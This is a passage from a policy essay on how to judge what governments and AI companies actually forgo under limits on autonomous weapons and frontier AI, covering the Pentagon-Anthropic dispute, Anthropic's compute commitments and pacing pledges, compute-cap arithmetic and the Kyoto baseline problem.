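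### Rules, contracts and testimony

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can satisfy by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

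If officials approved a weapon and then withdrew it because of a pledge, that would be a forgone plan. Congress could notice such a withdrawal, because the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and must report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. The public may see little of these reports and notices.

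Other documents can weaken a rule without changing its text. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a January Pentagon memorandum on AI had apparently removed the requirement for human judgement. In April the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as part of the directive. Both may be right, since a memorandum can set new policy while the older directive formally remains in force.

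Procurement notices are especially useful for China, which does not publish a detailed defence budget. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined about 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI. These covered autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, and software for logistics and target recognition. From these and other data, they estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

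China's public procurement notices show what its army is buying at a given time, so they are a reasonable baseline for judging a later pledge. But they leave out secret contracts, which probably cover the most sensitive weapons. If notices for a certain kind of system stopped after a pledge, China might have cancelled the work or just stopped advertising it.

Testimony is easier to find but is usually weaker evidence. In April 2026 Hegseth told senators that AI gives an advantage in "targeting cycles" and much else, according to Good Morning America (2026). He was defending a budget, so he would have praised AI with or without plans for autonomous weapons. The lists of unfunded priorities that American commanders send to Congress each year are more specific, but they include only plans that commanders have requested.

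| Indicator | What would count as a forgone plan | Who can see it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request | Funded work that stops after the pledge, with no successor elsewhere | The public for totals; Congress for secret programmes | Money moves to another line, or Congress never approved it |
| Directives and waivers | An approved weapon that officials withdraw | Congress, and the public in part | Officials reclassify the weapon so that the rule no longer applies |
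| Procurement notices | A cancelled contract or tender for a banned function | Anyone, for open contracts | Buying continues in secret or inside a larger contract |
| Testimony by the services | An officer names a programme that the pledge ended | The public, or Congress in closed sessions | Services ask for more than they expect to get |
| Cancelled projects | The staff, money and task all disappear | Insiders first, auditors later | The project continues under a new name |

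Software makes all of these problems worse. The naval powers could not quickly turn the ships they scrapped in 1922 into something else, but a software update can give a remotely piloted drone the ability to choose targets, and another can remove it. Programmers may use the same code to find a damaged vehicle and to attack one. The Pentagon could therefore cancel an "autonomous targeting" project and continue nearly all of the work under the label "navigation" or "decision support".

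Physical inspection is less useful for military AI than it was for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for what a trained AI system will do. A historian would learn more by tracking what happens to a programme's engineers and at its test ranges. If the engineers leave, and nobody runs live trials without an operator choosing the target, the government has probably given something up, whatever it calls the remaining work.

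### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government openly refused to accept two limits on its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to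 compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would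 probably agree.

A customer can reject a supplier's terms without wanting to do what they forbid, so the Pentagon's refusal to rule out two uses of AI does not show that it was planning either. The day before the deadline, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, AP reported. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses.

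Parnell's statement is weak evidence, since a spokesman would have said much the same if the Pentagon did have plans. The January order is better evidence that it had none, because the order applied to every AI supplier and every lawful use and did not single out weapons or surveillance. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model in autonomous weapons. The dispute therefore hasn't revealed any plan that was funded or even requested.

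The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance suggests that the government valued those options. It had worked under both restrictions for months without treating them as a security risk, and had given Anthropic a top secret clearance during that time. It was then willing to lose a model with what Hegseth called "exquisite capabilities" to be rid of them. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review, so Anthropic's limit was stricter than the government's own rule. Parnell said that the surveillance was already illegal, in which case the Pentagon should have given up nothing by promising not to do it. Anthropic answered that the law had not anticipated what AI can do with information about Americans. The Pentagon was preserving its freedom to use AI in ways that the law allows but Anthropic would forbid.

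The harshness of the government's response is a poor measure of how much that freedom was worth. The California court concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a company they found arrogant. It also noted that on 4 March, after the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Other suppliers were available, so losing Claude may not have been a great sacrifice for the government.

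The two explanations imply different reactions to limits that do not come from a company. If officials objected only to a supplier's veto, they should have little objection to the same limits in a law or treaty. In Geneva, where no supplier was involved, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, which is some evidence that it wants to keep the option for itself. But it may also have doubted that Russia would obey a treaty, a worry that would not apply to an American law. The AI Guardrails Act, a bill described in *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance and restrict autonomous lethal weapons. Departments rarely welcome new limits from Congress, so opposition to the bill would be only weak evidence that the United States wants to keep the option. Support for it would be much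 stronger evidence that officials objected to who sets the rules.

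## Testing limits on the development of advanced AI

President Nixon's staff could order the departments that owned biological weapons to report on what the weapons were worth, but private companies do most of the planning for advanced AI. Fujimoto and Benz repeat a comparison that Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison made in 2023, that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while companies are leading that of AI. A government that promised to limit advanced AI would mostly be giving up companies' plans, and it might not know what those plans were.

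The baseline for a pledge to limit advanced AI is what the country's companies would have done without it, plus whatever its government was doing itself. Shareholders may lose money from a limit that the government regards as a gain, and a limit on every company may benefit the leading one. Companies have no duty to open their archives after 25 or 30 years, but some of their records become public much sooner than a government's. For example, Anthropic published its spending commitments as of September 2026 about five weeks later.

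The kinds of evidence that historians use for weapons have rough counterparts for AI:

| Evidence about weapons | Counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reviews | Company roadmaps and prospectuses; government AI strategies | Their authors want to attract investors, staff or votes |
| Budgets | Capital spending, chip orders and power contracts | The same chips can train a new model or run an old one |
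| Lobbying by armed services | Lobbying by companies and ministries | A company may want a limit that holds back its rivals |
| Cancelled programmes | Delayed models and data centres | Shortages of money, chips or power also cause delays |

### Roadmaps and strategies

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a ban on that work took effect before then, OpenAI would have to give up its plan. The announcement is weaker evidence than a secret policy review, because ambitious goals help a company hire and raise money. Still, OpenAI says it met its own deadline for the intern, so its next date deserves some credence.

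A prospectus is a more trustworthy kind of roadmap, since American law makes a company liable if it misleads investors in one. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from it that the company's core plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models. He also noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. If he is right, a ban on recursive self-improvement would remove the core of Anthropic's business plan. However, companies have a reason to exaggerate their prospects, because investors pay for growth, and the threat of a lawsuit probably deters false statements of fact more than hopeful forecasts.

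Government strategies are usually vaguer. The European Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (November 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave this figure at a summit in Dublin that month and said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. The €30 billion is a better baseline because the €500 billion is closer to a request than a funded plan, though even the smaller sum depends partly on private investors.

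China's published plans set targets for influence and use. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI agents and intelligent devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet the targets for use with existing models, so by that measure it might give up little by accepting a limit on training new ones. Neither plan gives a figure for the size of future training runs, which an observer would need to know.

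### What $895 billion of commitments can measure

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mainly for computing, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These commitments are the closest equivalent in AI to a multi-year defence programme, but they would be easy to misuse as evidence.

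About $213.8 billion of the November figure, or 24 percent, may never be paid because it belongs to agreements that one side can end or that depend on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise the money to build. Later commitments are less firm than earlier ones; only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first twelve months is conditional. Roughly half of the total falls after 2030, and a baseline that far ahead is little better than a guess because the industry changes so fast.

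A contract's length can also overstate what a company would lose by accepting a limit. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out. From December 2026, the remaining payments total about $37.5 billion. If a new limit made the capacity useless, Anthropic could cancel and pay only about $3.75 billion for the notice period.

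Under other contracts, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity, with some exceptions. A limit on development would not save this money. The company would lose the difference between what the chips would have earned under its original plan and what they could earn in some other use.

That difference may be small, because a company that can't use its chips to train a new model can still use them to serve customers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours slowing AI down, identifies two main uses for the computing power that a limit would free: earning revenue, most obviously by running existing models, and safety research. The unfinished battleship *Washington* had no such second use. A historian who counted the whole $895.4 billion as the price of a training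 limit would therefore greatly overstate it.

The commitments are better evidence that Anthropic expected to keep growing. They also give the company a strong reason to resist any limit that would reduce demand for its models, since it would still have to pay what it had committed.

### Lobbying over a proposed ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law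 could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

How much companies would lose depends on how courts read the definition. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in the title of a November article that the bill would "criminalize today's AI". If so, companies would lose products they already sell as well as models they plan to build. Casar has since described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would not affect existing products, but it would stop work that is central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans.

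Sanders has lobbied for the bill mainly by trying to make it an election issue. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." Six days after the bill appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a much milder document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "police yourselves" while pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The companies may have to pay for audits, but they did not promise to build anything more slowly. President Trump backed more data centres at the same time (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

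Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to audits and admit outside evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace the development of the most capable models. But he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

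As with the armed services and landmines, the details of such a position are more useful than the fact of opposition. Amodei was willing to accept a law that slowed Anthropic down, as long as it slowed the others too, but not one that stopped them all. This suggests that Anthropic would most hate to lose the ability to keep building at all. There is a less generous reading. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic Dave Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. An equal limit can hurt the leader less than it hurts a rival who is catching up, which would make Amodei's position what Maurer calls arms control for advantage.

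Amodei's position had been similar in June, when Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause. The company's conditions were that several leading laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each be able to check on the others (Quartz (2026)). Nobody expected these conditions to be met soon, so the offer committed Anthropic to very little. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before.

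More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development (Fortune, 2026). They gave up nothing by signing, because they asked for tools to use if slowing down ever became necessary. Their support for an actual slowdown might be better evidence, since they could then lose bonuses and interesting work.

Lobbying records will be of limited help. American companies must report every quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take or how much they spend on each bill. Even if a company did spend little on this bill, that wouldn't prove it had little to lose. The White House was committed to self-regulation, so the bill had little chance of becoming law in 2026, and few companies would spend much to stop it.

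### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic made two promises specific enough to test. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It also postponed the first and longest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

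Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, which would make the waits total 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

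To judge what Anthropic gave up, an observer would need to know how soon its researchers normally start using a new model. If Anthropic already tests each model for two weeks before anyone relies on it, it loses nothing by waiting. If researchers start on the first day, they lose two weeks of using a better tool. The prospectus is some evidence of a real but small loss. Mowshowitz had concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from admitting evaluators, but five weeks later it did slow down alone.

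Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap between that and Anthropic's own 14-day wait roughly indicates how much the company fears its competitors. The gap may shrink, since Amodei said the company's wait could grow over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026)).

The six-week delay looks like a larger sacrifice, but its timing makes its cause uncertain. Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus that it had put off training a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026)). This may well be the same delay. If it is, most of it came from a security problem that Anthropic had decided to fix before the November essay, and the new policy doesn't account for the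 whole six weeks. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the same caution could have motivated both the security delay and the policy.

Share prices provide a kind of evidence that nobody had for biological weapons. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with a large unexpected loss. But investors already knew about a delay of more than a month, and share prices move for many reasons.

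A company's conduct after calling for a slowdown can also be ambiguous. On 19 September, days after Amodei first called for one, three sources told reporters that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum (The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026)). This is weak evidence that the call was insincere, because a company can release a model it has already trained and still slow down the next one.

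### A cap on training compute

Many proposals for limiting AI would cap training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. A cap is easier to assess than most promises because both the limit and the plan are numbers. If *C* is the cap and *P* is the largest run a company planned, the share it forgoes is

*F* = 1 − *C* / *P*,

or zero if the cap is higher than the plan. Suppose a company plans a run of 10^28 operations and the cap is 3 × 10^27. It forgoes 70 percent.

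The same cap can require other signatories to give up much less. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap also applied to compute, and the largest runs grew fourfold a year, the leading Chinese plan would be about 4.5 × 10^27 operations, and China would forgo about 33 percent of it. The European Commission has described a gigafactory as having around 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, the total is about 9 × 10^26 operations. That is below the cap, so a country that planned to train on a single gigafactory would forgo nothing.

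A cap on training compute can also require no sacrifice at first but a large one later. If the cap is 100 times the largest run so far, and the largest runs grow by a factor of *g* each year, it starts to bind after ln 100 / ln *g* years, or about 3.3 years with fourfold growth. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute for the largest training runs had been growing four to five times a year since 2010, so fourfold is the low end of that range.

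| Growth in the largest runs | Years until the cap binds | Share forgone one year after that |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 6.6 | 50% |
| Fourfold a year | 3.3 | 75% |
| Fivefold a year | 2.9 | 80% |

The length of the agreement therefore matters as much as the cap, as it did for the missile freeze in SALT I. With fourfold growth, a three-year agreement at this level would expire before it stopped anything. By the end of a five-year agreement, companies would be limited to a run about 90 percent smaller than the one they would otherwise have made that year.

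Like the projection that the Soviet Union would have 2,500 missiles, these projections assume that a trend will continue, and it may not. Each larger run needs more chips, electricity and money, and the growth since 2010 began from runs that were cheap by today's standards. If financial limits slowed growth to twofold a year, a five-year agreement would require the companies to give up nothing, even though it would have looked like a very deep cut when measured against a forecast from the earlier trend.

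Some proposals would cap training runs far below the size of existing ones. Finke bases his model agreement on a 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit training runs of more than about 10^24 operations, a level companies passed years ago. A company planning a run of 10^28 operations would have to give up 99.99 percent of that computation, which would be a sacrifice against any reasonable baseline.

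However, Finke explains that a cap on compute would not pause AI development, because companies would keep improving their data and algorithms. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company held to 3 × 10^27 operations could match its original 10^28 plan after about 14 months. The researchers' estimates of the halving time ranged from 5 to 14 months, which would make the delay between nine months and two years. So a company might permanently give up 70 percent of its planned compute and delay its progress by only a year or so. The delay could be shorter if AI speeds up the research, or longer if researchers need very large runs to find better algorithms.

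### Declaring plans in advance

The easiest way to get a baseline would be for each state to declare, before negotiating, how much compute its companies planned to use and which data centres they meant to build. But a state gains by exaggerating these plans.

Suppose two governments agree to cut their largest planned training runs by 30 percent. One plans a run of 10^28 operations but declares 1.5 × 10^28. Its cap is then 1.05 × 10^28, slightly more than it wanted, so it gives up nothing. The other declares its plan honestly and loses the full 30 percent. Inflating a plan is much cheaper than starting a programme as a bargaining chip, because it doesn't require building anything.

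The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, agreed in December 1997, is the best-known case of a baseline that was too generous. Most industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, measured against 1990. Russia promised only to stay at its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen by roughly a third after the end of the Soviet Union, when its economy collapsed. Without having to cut anything, Russia ended up with nearly 6 billion tonnes more in allowances than it needed over the five years, a surplus that critics called "hot air".

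The protocol also let countries sell spare allowances, so a buyer could keep emitting in exchange for a cut that Russia had not made on purpose. Russia sold very little of its surplus, partly because the United States, which would have been the largest buyer, never joined. The other governments did get something for their generosity, because Russia ratified the protocol in 2004 and it could not have taken effect otherwise after the American refusal.

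The Kyoto Protocol based Russia's emissions limit on its 1990 emissions. That figure was accurate, but it no longer described what Russia would emit without a treaty. An AI agreement could repeat this mistake even if everyone reported honestly. If it based limits on the plans that companies published during a boom, and the money then ran out, the limits would allow those companies far more compute than they would use anyway.

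Factories inflated a baseline more deliberately under another part of the protocol, which let companies earn credits by destroying industrial waste gases. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015), by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, reports that the Russian plants began producing much more of the waste once they could earn credits for destroying it. An AI company that expected next year's limit to depend on this year's compute would have a similar reason to run a large, wasteful training job this year.

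Governments later partly fixed this problem by agreeing that, for the protocol's second period, a country would have to cancel any allowances above its average emissions in 2008 to 2010. Recent measurements are harder to inflate than forecasts. An equivalent baseline for AI would be the compute that companies bought and used over several years before anyone proposed an agreement. But that baseline would penalise a country that was about to expand, which might then refuse to sign.

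A uniform cap removes one reason to exaggerate plans. If every company faces the same limit of 3 × 10^27 operations, declaring a larger plan does not bring a larger allowance. Governments could still exaggerate to get credit for a larger sacrifice or to demand concessions in return. Some might instead hide their plans, because announcing an enormous training run may alarm rivals into starting their own.

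### Which records outsiders can check

Plans that a company disclosed for another purpose, before a limit was being discussed, are the most useful baseline. Investors, lenders and landlords lose money if a company exaggerates its needs, and they record some of the plans themselves. In July, TeraWulf, which owns data centres, disclosed a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic has also agreed with Amazon on up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and Broadcom on another five, according to an announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

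An observer can use these figures to estimate a rough upper limit on training. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws two kilowatts, 401 megawatts would power about 200,000 chips. Under the same assumptions as for the gigafactory, those chips could do about 1.7 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^28 operations in 100 days would need about 2.3 gigawatts, so a company planning one would have to lease much larger sites, link several together or train for longer. On paper, Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers provide easily enough capacity for such a run. But most of that capacity may go to serving customers, and an observer can't tell from a lease how much is used for training.

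The public record also has gaps. Cape Fear Advisors found that a reported $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. Private companies disclose less, and Chinese laboratories publish little that would reveal their future training runs. Under an agreement that relied on voluntary disclosure, it would be much easier to judge the restraint of American listed companies than anyone else's.

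The missing figure is how a company divides its compute between training, research and customers. The AI Futures Project would regulate this division, and a record of it from before a pledge would be more useful than any spending total. Outside evaluators could provide such a record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators from groups such as METR ongoing, "employee-like access" so that they could verify its safety commitments, and the company has since begun working with some. If evaluators could also see the training schedule, they could record what Anthropic planned to do before it made a pledge. That would be almost like reading a state's policy review before it had reached a decision. However, the evaluators depend on the company's consent and would probably have to keep most of what they learned confidential.

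Such a record would go out of date quickly. Finke cites plans to build a gigawatt-scale data centre in 12 months, and the fastest frontier facility so far took about four months. A two-year-old plan would therefore miss much of what companies could have built since. For much the same reason, Finke suggests that states should be able to leave an agreement with only four months' notice.

He also warns about limits with a fixed end date. Companies that expected a cap to lapse could use the time to prepare, for example by stockpiling chips and improving their methods, and then train very large models as soon as it ended. A company might forgo 70 percent of its planned compute in each year of the agreement and make up much of the shortfall in the year after.
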